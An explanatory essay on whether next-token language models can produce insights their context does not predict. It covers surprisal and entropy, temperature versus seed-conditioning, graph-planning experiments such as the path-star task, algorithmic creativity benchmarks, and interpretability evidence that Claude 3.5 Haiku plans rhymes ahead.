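# Can next-token generation produce insights that the preceding text does not predict?

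## What it means for generated text to be unpredictable

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the program computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Nearly all chatbots and coding assistants generate text this way.

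Readers, including experts, find ideas in model output that they would never have predicted. In July 2026, for example, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its model Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when polynomial maps can be reversed. The essay *Brute intelligence* (2026) quotes the Fields Medalist Terence Tao, to whom the example "appears like a massive miracle". Yet every token comes from probabilities computed from the preceding text, so any idea in the output would seem to be one that the text had already made likely. Whether such a result counts as unpredictable depends on who or what is predicting it, and a few definitions from information theory make the question precise.

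### Tokens, probabilities and bits

Write $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. The next-token distribution is the set of probabilities $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, one for each token in the vocabulary. The chain rule of probability turns these one-step probabilities into the probability of a whole text:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) defines an autoregressive language model by this formula. The model generates text by drawing tokens one after another from the formula's factors. The chain rule holds for any probability distribution over texts, so writing token by token rules out no text in principle. Any limit on what models can write must come from how well they compute each factor.

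"Next-token prediction" can mean generating text one token at a time, or training a model to predict each token of an existing text from the actual tokens before it. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) argues that the two should be kept separate, because this training can fail to teach planning on some tasks even when generating one token at a time is not the cause. Most current models are also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers for being correct or helpful, so their probabilities are no longer estimates of what a person would write next.

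Surprisal measures how unexpected an event was to a given predictor. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened:

$$s(x_t)=-\log_2 p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

An event with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Logarithms turn products into sums, so by the chain rule the surprisal of a passage is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. Entropy is the average surprisal of a distribution, $H=\sum_i p_i\log_2(1/p_i)$. It measures how uncertain the next token is before sampling. It is 6 bits if 64 tokens are equally likely and close to zero if one token has nearly all the probability.

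These measures are older than language models. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon (1951) asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter and supplied the right letter after each mistake. The person guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly. The mistakes clustered at the beginnings of words and syllables, where, Shannon explained, the line of thought has more room to branch. He estimated the entropy of ordinary literary English at about one bit per letter given up to 100 letters of context, compared with 4.7 bits if all 26 letters were equally likely. Most of a text is therefore easy to predict for someone who has read what precedes it.

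Temperature is the setting that controls how freely a program draws from the distribution. At temperature $T$ it replaces each probability $p_i$ by

$$p_i^{(T)}=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of $T=1$ leaves the distribution unchanged. Higher values flatten it, which makes rare tokens more likely, and lower values sharpen it. In the limit as $T$ approaches zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so sampling is no longer random.

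### Four predictors

A thought experiment in Shannon's paper shows how much surprise depends on the predictor. Someone guesses the letters of a passage, and a dash replaces each letter guessed correctly. Given the result, the guesser's identical twin would make the same guesses and could restore the whole passage, but the dashes would be nearly useless to anyone else. For text that a language model generates, four predictors matter, and they can differ widely in how well they predict the same sentence.

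When most people call an idea surprising, they mean that a human reader would not have predicted it. Psycholinguists estimate a reader's probabilities with the cloze task, in which people complete an unfinished sentence and the share who give a certain word is used as its probability. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, argue that current models predict the next word much better than readers do because they retain far more facts and all of the text they have just processed. For example, a model will tend to give *Tupelo* a high probability at the end of a sentence about where Elvis Presley was born, while many readers would not know the answer. In studies from about 2022 onwards, models that predict text more accurately have matched human reading times less well.

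Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, compared people's completions of some 3,000 sentences with the probabilities from three small models. The best rank correlation was 0.45, and people and models agreed least about improbable words. Insights, if there are any, would be among these improbable continuations, which the cloze task can hardly measure. Oh and Linzen estimate that it would take many millions of participants to distinguish the probabilities of two rare words. A claim that an expert would have given an idea one chance in a million is therefore a judgement, not based on any count.

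Anyone running the model can read off its exact next-token distribution at every position. This distribution is limited as a guide to ideas because it covers only the next token and doesn't show whether a certain argument will appear three sentences later.

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train to read some piece of information, such as whether the eventual answer will be right, from a model's activations, the large arrays of numbers it computes while processing text. A probe may find signs of something that the next-token distribution does not yet show. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues used a related technique that needs no training, converting the activations at each layer of a model directly into next-word probabilities. The final predictions of two of their models, GPT-2 and Pythia, had a correlation of 0.92, but the probabilities changed sharply at the last layer in GPT-2 and rose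 gradually from layer to layer in Pythia. Two models can therefore make similar final predictions but differ in how early an observer with access to the activations could predict a word.

The last predictor is the same model resampled many times. Researchers restart generation from one point in a text, say a thousand times, and count how many continuations contain the idea. This count estimates how likely the model is to produce the idea, which the one-step distribution doesn't show because the idea can appear in many wordings and at many places.

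### An idea that costs 6 bits

Suppose that a model is working on a problem about whole numbers, and that its next sentence proposes to treat the problem as one about points on a curve. The sentence takes 20 tokens. The first, which opens the word "Geometrically", had a probability of 1/64. Once that token is in place the other 19 are almost certain, with a probability of 0.99 each. The surprisal of the whole sentence under the model's own distribution is

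$$\log_2 64+19\times\log_2\frac{1}{0.99}\approx 6+0.3\ \text{bits}$$

If a reader would have given the idea one chance in a million, its surprisal for that reader is $\log_2 10^6$, or about 20 bits. Its surprisal under the model's distribution is about 14 bits lower, so the model assigned the idea a probability about 15,000 times higher than the reader did.

Resampling can lower the idea's surprisal further. If the model's working has thirty places where the idea could enter, each with a 1/64 chance, about 38 percent of complete runs will contain it. Measured from the start of the run, the idea has a surprisal of 1.4 bits, which makes it close to routine. This can't be inferred from the 1/64 probability of the token "Geometrically" alone.

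None of these numbers measures quality, since a spelling mistake can also have a surprisal of 6 bits. We are interested here in leaps, where a step $a$ in a generated text is a leap if a stated predictor $q$ gives it a low probability $q(a\mid c)$ after the text so far, $c$, and a good result is much more likely after $c$ and $a$ than after $c$ alone. The first condition has no meaning unless the predictor is specified.

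### The draw and the observer

Sceptics think that building a system on prediction works against originality. Olatunji and Sheppard (2025), in *Next Token Prediction Is a Dead End for Creativity*, argue that next-token models favour surface coherence over spontaneity and improvisational risk. Their case study is battle rap, where performers answer each other's insults on the spot. AIhub's *Why AI can't take over creative writing* (2025) compares drawing a token to finding a text with a similar context and copying its next word. David Cropley, a creativity researcher at the University of South Australia, proposes a numerical limit on such models' creativity in *The Cat Sat on the xxx?* (2025). PsyPost's *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity* describes his argument that a word must be probable to fit its context, but a probable word is not novel. ScienceBlog's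 *Why Machines Can't Match Our Wildest Ideas* gives the limit as 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is also the largest value of $p(1-p)$, which is a word's creativity score if its fit is its probability $p$, its novelty is $1-p$, and its creativity is the product of the two.

One reply is that the preceding text determines only the probabilities for the next token. The model draws the token itself at random, so it sometimes picks an improbable one. That token then becomes part of the context, and the model computes distributions that it would otherwise never have computed. For example, after the model draws "Geometrically", the calculation is about curves. A reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer, can contain thousands of points where this could happen, and an improbable token at one of them can determine what the next several pages are about.

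Franceschelli and Musolesi accept that reasoning steps shape the prompts that follow them and so can move the final product away from the existing space of solutions. They doubt that the steps can move it very far, because each one is still a sample from a probabilistic model of human language. They conclude that current systems can combine familiar ideas and explore a field but cannot transform it.

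The opposing argument is that surprise depends on the observer, and that an unexpected idea mostly reflects a pattern that the model learned in training but the reader did not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, gives an example in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). A person makes up nonsense words, ending with "mongo". A mind that had read the person's entire social media history might give "mongo" a probability of 20 percent, a surprisal of 2.3 bits. The person's friends would have given it a probability near zero.

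Yudkowsky argues more broadly that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Anyone can write a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes, but predicting the primes from the product requires factoring it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) repeats an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever: the author of a murder mystery can choose the culprit first and invent the clues afterwards, while a model that predicts the name in the final chapter has to solve the case. Training on prediction thus rewards a model for finding structure that the writers of its training text did not need to use. Output that follows this structure will look like inspiration to a reader who does not see the structure.

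Several replies to the post objected that its argument does not fully support its title. Training a model to predict text does not settle what kind of system the training produces. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) distinguishes the process that shaped a model from the calculations inside it. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, he argues, but a person doing arithmetic is not thinking about either. Prediction likewise shaped the language model, but what runs inside it is probably a model of the world. His concrete evidence is a study at Anthropic of how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that Claude represents features of the task as helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space and compares quantities by rotating them. This is unlike looking up how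 often a line break follows a given word, so the finding is evidence against the idea that the model merely copies. But the study covers only one narrow task, and Alexander extends its finding to reasoning in general largely by analogy with the brain.

The worked example shows how much the two replies really disagree about. With $p$ for the model's probability and $q$ for the reader's,

$$\log_2\frac{1}{q}=\log_2\frac{1}{p}+\log_2\frac{p}{q}$$

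and the reader's 20 bits split into 6 and 14. The draw accounts for the 6: the model could easily have written something else. The other 14 come from structure in the model's distribution that the reader lacked. Each argument is right about its own share, and how large the shares are in a real case is something to measure.

The same calculation weakens the sceptics' claim of a trade-off. Cropley derives fit and novelty from the same probability distribution, so more of one means less of the other. But novelty depends on the reader's probabilities, which differ from the model's, so a step can be fairly likely under the model and extremely unlikely to the reader. The undated paper *Assistance not usurpation* makes a more basic mistake when it infers an "insurmountable novelty ceiling" from the premise that models select the most probable continuation, because at ordinary temperatures they do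 not always do so. The sceptics would have a stronger argument if they claimed that models give good new ideas too little probability, but they would need evidence from cases to support it.

### What a random draw can contribute

A die contains no information about number theory. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, states this in general form. Let $W$ be the unknown solution to a problem, $X$ everything the model starts from (its prompt and its trained parameters) and $Y$ the text it produces. Then

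$$I(Y;W)\le I(X;W)$$

where $I$ stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Finzi and colleagues point out that the inequality covers random transformations as well as deterministic ones. Randomness can move a text to a new place, but it cannot make that place a good one.

Much of the value must come from how the model distributes probability. If a program drew 20 tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, each token would carry 15.6 bits of information, and the sentence about points on a curve would carry 312. Under the model's distribution, the sentence carries only about 6 bits. The so-called lucky draw was a choice among a few dozen sensible openings, because training had already ruled out nearly everything else.

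Raising the temperature is a poor substitute for a better distribution. Take the 20-token sentence again, and suppose that each position offers just one alternative token. At temperature 2, the opening token becomes seven times as likely, rising from 1.6 to 11 percent. But the right token at each of the other 19 positions drops from 99 to 91 percent, so the chance of getting all 19 right falls from 83 to 16 percent. The complete sentence becomes only 1.4 times as likely as before. In *The Creative Limits of Next-token Prediction*, an invited talk at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, Aditi Raghunathan said that sampling with temperature damages coherence in practice, while adding noise to the model's input works as well or better. Noise in the input is set before generation begins, so the model can compute a coherent text around it.

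The rest of the value comes from selection after the draw. A verifier, such as a test, a proof checker or an expert, checks whether an attempt is correct and so adds information that the draw lacked. Tao has proposed the label "artificial general cleverness" for systems that work this way. The Decoder's *Terence Tao proposes "artificial general cleverness" as a more honest label* reports his idea that partly improvised and possibly random methods succeed at many tasks, especially when strict testing filters out the wrong results. With a reliable verifier, a user needs about 64 attempts on average to find an idea at 6 bits, and about a million to find one at 20 bits. Without a verifier, the user has to recognise the 6-bit idea among sixty-odd other continuations.

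### Surprise without randomness

In practice, computers draw tokens with pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short number, the seed, into a long stream of random-looking digits. Sampling is therefore deterministic, as Finzi and colleagues note, although the discussion so far has treated the draw as truly random. An observer with the model's parameters, the prompt, the seed and enough computing time could work out every token in advance, including "Geometrically", and would have a surprisal of zero. This observer is equivalent to Shannon's identical twin, which a computer program can actually have.

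A program can surprise people without even simulated randomness. Turing (1950) responded to the objection that a machine can never take anyone by surprise by saying that machines frequently surprised him, largely because he had not calculated carefully enough what to expect of them. He thought the objection rested on the false assumption that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once. He had also written a small program for the Manchester computer that, given any sixteen-figure number, returned another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn from its replies how to predict the next.

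Finzi and colleagues give this observation a mathematical form. Shannon's entropy describes an observer with unlimited computing power, for whom a deterministic calculation can never add information. If a generator stretches a 128-bit seed into a million bits, the entropy of the output is still at most 128 bits. Yet an observer with realistic computing power cannot tell the output of a good generator from a million coin tosses, and for that observer the entropy is close to a million. To deal with such cases, consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a fixed time limit $T$, and choose the program $P^*$ that minimises

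$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

that is, the length of the program in bits plus the average surprisal that remains when someone uses it to predict the data $X$. The remaining surprisal is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks like noise to this observer. The length of $P^*$ is the "epiplexity", the amount of structure the observer can learn.

An experiment with cellular automata shows that output can be unpredictable without containing patterns a model can learn. The automata were rows of black and white cells, in which a fixed rule updates every cell from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates, under three rules of about equal simplicity. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly, and there was little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so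 the output was effectively noise to them even though the rule fully determines it. Rule 54 lay in between. Predictions kept improving during training because the rule generates recurring patterns that a model can learn to recognise.

A language model at temperature zero can surprise a reader in either of these ways. Its parameters and the prompt determine everything it writes, but a reader who cannot redo the calculation cannot predict the result. The reader learns nothing from the surprise if the text is like the output of rule 30, but if it is more like that of rule 54, the reader can study the surprising step, find the pattern behind it and better predict the next step of its kind.

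## Graph tasks built to require a leap

A model can only follow a pattern its readers have missed if it learned that pattern in training. Critics of next-token prediction doubt that training teaches such patterns when good output requires planning. They argue that errors compound as a model generates text, and that next-token learning teaches the wrong thing to begin with. People often confuse these two complaints. Researchers have separated them with small puzzles about graphs, which are networks of labelled nodes joined by edges. A program can check exactly whether an output in these puzzles is correct and whether it appeared in the training data.

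### Compounding errors

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued that small errors accumulate exponentially over a long autoregressive answer. Suppose that a model picks a wrong token with probability $\epsilon$ at every step. The probability that an answer of $L$ tokens contains no error is then

$$(1-\epsilon)^L$$

With an error rate of 1 percent and 200 tokens, this comes to 13 percent.

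The formula treats errors as independent and equally likely at every step. It also counts any departure from a single correct answer as a failure, which is wrong for a model that can correct itself. If the model in this example later repaired nine errors in ten, its effective error rate would be 0.1 percent and its chance of success 82 percent. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan similarly reply that a program wrapped around the model can check its steps and backtrack. This works only if the model usually predicts the next token well, and they think the deeper problem is that training can fail to produce such a model.

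### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan built a puzzle to show this kind of failure. It uses a path-star graph, in which several branches of equal length run outwards from a central node and never meet. The prompt lists the edges in random order, then gives the central node and a goal node at the end of one branch. The model has to write the path from the centre to the goal.

For example, a graph with two branches might have the edges 4→17, 17→52, 52→61, 4→8, 8→90 and 90→23. If the goal is 23, the answer is 4, 8, 90, 23. The path is easy to find by working backward from 23, because only 90 leads to 23 and only 8 leads to 90. It is harder to find by working forward from the centre, 4, because 4 leads to both 17 and 8 and neither edge shows which branch ends at 23.

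Next-token learning allows a shortcut. When the model has to predict 90, it already has the true earlier token, 8, in its input and can look up the edge that begins with 8. It can then find 23 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

The lookup fails only at the node right after the centre, where the path branches. Once a model has learned the lookup, it can predict the other nodes without working backwards, so they don't help it learn to do so. It must learn the entire backward search only from whether it picked the right branch, and a search with three of four steps correct scores no better than a random guess. If each of the four steps could be any of ten operations, the model would have 10,000 combinations to try and no feedback on which were close.

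The experiments trained a small transformer (the standard architecture for language models), the pretrained model GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 graphs each. On new graphs of the same shape, all three picked a branch at random, finding the correct path 19 to 20 percent of the time with five branches and about 49 percent with two. The prompt fully determines the right branch, but next-token learning did not produce a model that could predict it. The right branch has a surprisal of zero for anyone who can solve the puzzle, and $\log_2 5$, or 2.3 bits, for someone guessing among five branches.

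The models failed at choosing the first node, not because errors compounded along the path. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the correct first node, the small transformer completed paths as long as 40 nodes with few errors. When they supplied a random neighbour of the centre instead, models trained on five branches followed that branch to its tip in over 99 percent of cases, whether or not it led to the goal. All three models also solved the five-branch puzzle almost perfectly when trained on the answers in reverse order, from goal to centre, so the task was well within their abilities.

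Teacherless training removes the shortcut without reversing anything. For a prompt $p$ and a correct answer $r_1,\dots,r_L$, next-token learning maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_\theta(r_i\mid p,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Teacherless training replaces the true earlier tokens with copies of a meaningless dummy token:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_\theta(r_i\mid p,\$,\dots,\$)$$

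The model now has to work out every node from the prompt alone. GPT-2 Large reached 99 percent on the five-branch puzzle this way, and it learned the nodes nearest the goal first, which suggests it was working backwards. The small transformer and Mamba scored zero because they could not fit the training data without the shortcut.

### How far the failure extends

Others have reproduced the result. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that next-token training fails on graphs with just two branches, while training to predict several tokens ahead succeeds. But in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), training to predict several tokens ahead failed on a larger graph with five branches, and the only method that succeeded trained the model to predict the order of upcoming tokens. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn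 Compact World Models* (2025) reports that models that also learned to predict their own next internal state reached close to 100 percent accuracy on every path-star graph tested.

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) dispute that next-token training fails completely. They asked only for the node after the centre, which removes the shortcut but still requires the backward search. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned this search when the branches were three nodes long, but not when they were four. The shortest branches in the 2024 experiments had four nodes, so the two papers conflict less than they appear to.

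Scale helped less than one might expect. After fine-tuning (further training on the task), the much larger models GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B could handle branches of five nodes. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning trace switched off and a few solved examples in the prompt, did better than chance on branches of up to seven. Finding the method seems to be harder than using it. Fine-tuned models that had learned the method on shorter branches did better than chance on branches of up to eight nodes, although they had learned nothing from training directly on branches of six or more. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the backward steps before answering, the models could solve branches of twenty nodes after only 20 training updates.

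The failure also depends on whether the model reads a new graph in each prompt or memorises one graph during training. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had models memorise the edges of a single path-star graph. Next-token training then worked on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. In the best results, the models always chose the right branch for goals whose paths had never appeared in training.

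They could do this because training had placed nodes from the same branch close together in their internal representations. To find the right branch, a model only had to pick the neighbour of the centre that lay nearest the goal. This arrangement emerged even when the models trained only on single edges, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues show that the usual explanations do not account for it. A model can therefore represent a relation between two things that never appeared together in its training data. This matters because most of what a model draws on for a new idea is in its parameters, not in the prompt.

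### Four tasks with many right answers

A path-star puzzle has one right answer, so it can test planning but not originality. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed four tasks with many right answers. They based the tasks on two kinds of creativity described by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden: combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, and constructing new patterns within a set of rules. They left out her third kind, which transforms the rules.

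In two of the tasks, the model has to find hidden connections in a graph that it has memorised. In sibling discovery, it must generate two children of the same parent node, followed by the parent. This task is based on puns such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers", where the last word links "shoes" and "spies", which otherwise have little to do with each other. In triangle discovery, the model must generate three nodes that are all connected to one another. Nagarajan and colleagues compare this to finding a feedback loop in biology or a contradiction that appears only when several facts are put together.

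In the other two tasks, the model builds patterns and has no graph to remember. In circle construction, it writes a jumbled list of edges that can be rearranged into a single ring of nine nodes. Line construction is the same except that the edges must form a line. Two lists count as the same answer if they jumble the edges in the same way, even if the nodes have different names.

The score for all four tasks is the fraction of outputs that are coherent, absent from the training data and distinct from each other. If $T$ is the collection of outputs,

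$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{number of distinct outputs in }T\text{ that are coherent and unseen}}{|T|}$$

Nagarajan and colleagues call this "algorithmic creativity". A model scores low if it writes nonsense, copies its training examples or repeats one good answer, and the researchers can tell which of these happened. Making those distinctions is very hard with real ideas, because judges disagree about originality and nobody can search all of a large model's training data.

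### A sibling triple by hand

Suppose the training data contain the triples (g, f, Y), (e, d, Y), (h, c, X) and (b, i, Y). They show that Y is the parent of b, d, e, f, g and i, and that X is the parent of c and h. The output (e, g, Y) earns a point because it is new and e and g are both children of Y. A second copy earns no point, and neither does (e, d, Y), which is in the training data, or (e, d, X), which is false.

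The simplest way to produce (e, g, Y) is to choose the parent Y, draw two of its children and write them before Y. Y cannot be chosen after e is written, because e has no other parent. The need to plan is even stronger in a pun. "Shoes" could lead to many punchlines, so the writer has to have "sneakers" in mind before asking the question.

Next-token learning does little to make a model choose the parent, Y, before it writes e and g. By the time the model predicts Y, e and g are already in its input, and either one reveals the parent. Once it has learned this lookup, predicting the last token no longer trains it to choose Y in advance. Instead, the model learns which names tend to follow e.

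Learning the sibling pairs directly takes far more data than learning which children belong to each parent. The standard version of the task has 5 parents with 500 children each, which makes 2,500 parent-child links but about 1.25 million ordered pairs of siblings. The training set has 50,000 triples, so each child comes first in about 20 of them and is followed by only about 20 of its 499 siblings. A model that had learned each parent's children could follow a child with any of the 499, while one that had only learned the pairs would mostly repeat the 20 it saw in training. In general, with $m$ parents of $n$ children each, learning through the parent takes on the order of $mn$ examples, and learning the pairs directly takes on the order of $mn^2$.

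### What the training comparison found

The largest model in the experiments was Gemma, a pretrained Google model with 2 billion parameters. Nagarajan and colleagues fine-tuned one version with next-token learning and another with a mixture of next-token and teacherless training. The mixture raised the score on all four tasks, and by a factor of nearly five on the two discovery tasks. Both versions wrote their answers autoregressively, so the gain must have come from training. The next-token version lost most of its points by copying training examples, as expected from the argument about siblings.

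They also compared a GPT-2 model of 86 million parameters with a diffusion model of similar size. This kind of diffusion model learns by restoring text with tokens missing. To generate text, it starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many rounds, in any order. The diffusion model scored up to five times as high as the next-token model. Teacherless training gave models this small little or no benefit. In *Roll the dice and look before you leap*, a set of slides about the work, Nagarajan says the diffusion model's advantage does not extend to sibling discovery because the task appears to be too easy.

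If the shortcut is what hurts next-token learning, putting the parent first in every triple should help. It did, but the next-token model still performed much worse than a teacherless model trained on the original order. In the other three tasks, reordering cannot help because no node or edge has a special role and all of them have to fit together at once. Some methods try to repair next-token learning by changing the order of the text, but these tasks show that a better order does not always exist.

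The result is weaker than the one for path-star, where next-token learning failed outright. Here next-token learning succeeds but needs more data, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to close as the training set grows. The tasks also require only a modest kind of novelty. A perfect generator would give every valid sibling triple the same probability, with a surprisal of about 20 bits, and no triple would be better than another. The score therefore measures whether a model can produce new examples of a familiar type, but not whether it would find the one worth having.

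### Random letters in the prompt

Nagarajan and colleagues also used the four tasks to test seed-conditioning, which adds noise to the input as an alternative to raising the temperature. Each training example begins with a string of random letters, usually ten, unrelated to the example's content. To generate new answers, they give the trained model new random strings.

New strings of random letters led to varied and original answers even at temperature zero, though one would expect the model to learn to ignore the letters. Ten random capital letters carry 47 bits of information, more than enough to select one of 1.25 million triples. So a model can write something new and coherent without drawing an improbable token, as long as something random comes before the first word of the answer.

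Seed-conditioning did about as well as temperature sampling and sometimes better. The difference was large in Gemma, which scored almost nothing without the random-letter seeds at any temperature tested because it kept repeating the same answer. An independent reproduction by Vansh Bansal helped show that some of the advantage in the smaller GPT-2 model was an artefact of the software, which allowed only the 50 most probable tokens at each step. Sibling discovery has 2,500 children to choose from, so this limit excluded most of them, but a new seed could change which 50 were available. GPT-2's gain from the seeds on the two discovery tasks depended on this limit. The seeds also helped on the construction tasks, which use too few different tokens for the limit to matter.

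Nobody knows why the method works. Nagarajan and colleagues speculate that a model sampled at high temperature has to compute a distribution over many possible answers at once, while a seed lets it settle on one and work out the details. The seeds made answers more varied but did not reduce copying from the training data, and they did not help the diffusion model.

There are other ways to improve on temperature. *Multiple Token Divergence* (2025) trained transformers on the same four tasks and added a second control over how tokens are chosen. On every task, the best combination of the two controls scored significantly higher than the best temperature alone. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan, 2025) uses prefixes that do have a meaning, each standing for a different way of reasoning about a problem. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model this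 way made repeated attempts at reasoning problems four times as efficient, because fewer of them contained the same mistake.

### From small models to large ones

The graph experiments do not support the broad claim that standard autoregression is "fundamentally myopic", though Raghunathan cited them as evidence for it in the 2026 talk on creative limits. The better version of Gemma also generated its answers one token at a time, and the papers attribute the problem to the training objective. Raghunathan stayed closer to the evidence in *Visual General Intelligence* (Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues, 2026), concluding that "the learning objective matters" for this kind of creativity.

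It is unclear how far even the narrower claim applies to current models. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that success on a minimal task proves little about harder tasks, but that a model that fails the minimal task is guaranteed to fail the harder ones. This guarantee holds only if the harder task offers no other way to learn the skill. Vast training corpora contain the same patterns in many forms, including worked solutions that spell out the planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that a pretrained model might solve path-star for this reason. At least one large model plans ahead when it writes rhymes.

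In the only test on ordinary text, Nagarajan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models to summarise news articles. On one of two datasets, teacherless training made the larger models' summaries slightly more varied at the same quality. Random seeds made no difference. This is weak evidence either way, because a summary leaves little room for invention. Large models do repeat themselves when asked for research ideas, but that alone does not show that next-token learning is the cause.

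Reinforcement learning is a further complication, because it gives the model no ground-truth earlier tokens to copy from. Nagarajan replies that if reinforcement learning only brings out skills the model already has, it still matters how efficiently earlier training teaches them. He also asks how one would reward originality. A verifier can check whether a proof is correct, but usually not whether the idea behind it is new.

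Reasoning traces are the biggest difference between these experiments and current practice. The models in the creativity tasks wrote no intermediate text, so they had to choose the parent without writing it down. With a trace, a model could write the parent "Y" first, list some of its children and then give the answer in the required order. Once the parent was in the text, the rest would be easy to predict. Nagarajan and colleagues doubt that this would work when there are too many candidates to write out. But a trace does not have to list every candidate if the model's distribution already favours a few good ones. Experiments on graphs with meaningless labels can't measure how well it does so for real problems.

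## How a model chooses a rhyme before writing the line

Next-token learning fails to teach planning on some graph tasks, but a large model trained on ordinary text may still learn to plan. Rhyming verse is a convenient test because the second line of a couplet has to make sense and end in the right sound, and the writer knows that sound before starting the line. A model could improvise, looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, or it could choose a rhyme first and write towards it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024, writes rhyming couplets. They expected the model to improvise but found evidence that it plans.

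### Features and attribution graphs

A transformer's attention layers move information between token positions, and its MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process the information within each position. MLP neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the MLP layers, a "cross-layer transcoder", which reproduces their output with 30 million artificial neurons called features. Few features are active at once, and many stand for something a person can name, such as a word, a sound or a US state. The researchers label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

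An attribution graph shows how features led to one output token. Its nodes are features that were active on the prompt, and its edges show how strongly one feature affected another. The researchers trace the graph back from the output, remove the parts that had little influence and group related features. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph leads from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, Haiku produced "Sacramento".

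These tests are essential because the graph describes the substitute, not Haiku itself. The substitute copies its attention patterns from Haiku, so the graph cannot show why Haiku attends to one word and not another. The graph also contains "error nodes", which make up for whatever the features fail to reproduce and which nobody can interpret. The graph is therefore a hypothesis, and the best evidence for it is that changing the same features in Haiku changes the text as predicted.

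### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and gave "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," as the first line. Haiku, choosing the most probable token at every step, continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph back from "rabbit" and found important parts of it on the newline token that ends the first line.

The process starts at the word "it", which activates features for rhymes with that sound. At the newline, the rhyme features activate features for whole words that could end the next line, among them "rabbit" and "habit". These word features later strengthen others that make "rabbit" the most probable next token at the end of the line. The word features do not seem to be specialised for planning, since a similar feature for "green", found in another poem, responds to the word in many kinds of text, even when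 it is misspelt.

The candidate words also affect the middle of the line. In a separate graph for the word "like", the same "rabbit" features at the newline promoted features for comparisons, which are active just before phrases such as "like a". A comparison lets the line end naturally with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku dropped the comparison and wrote that the man's hunger was "a powerful habit".

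### Changing the planned word

To find where the choice takes place, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added the "green" feature at each token in turn. This changed the probability of the final word only at the newline. They then added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the added word in 70 percent of cases. One of these poems began "The silver moon casts its gentle light,". Haiku's own second line ended in "night", but with "green" added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line didn't rhyme, but it was sensible and fit the added word. In one example listed as a success, adding "rabbit" produced a line ending in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

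The 70 percent figure shows that Haiku usually follows a planned word when one is present, but not how often Haiku plans on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed these features in the other poems, or Haiku does not always plan. Across all kinds of prompts, their graphs gave them a satisfying explanation about a quarter of the time, and they chose their published cases from these.

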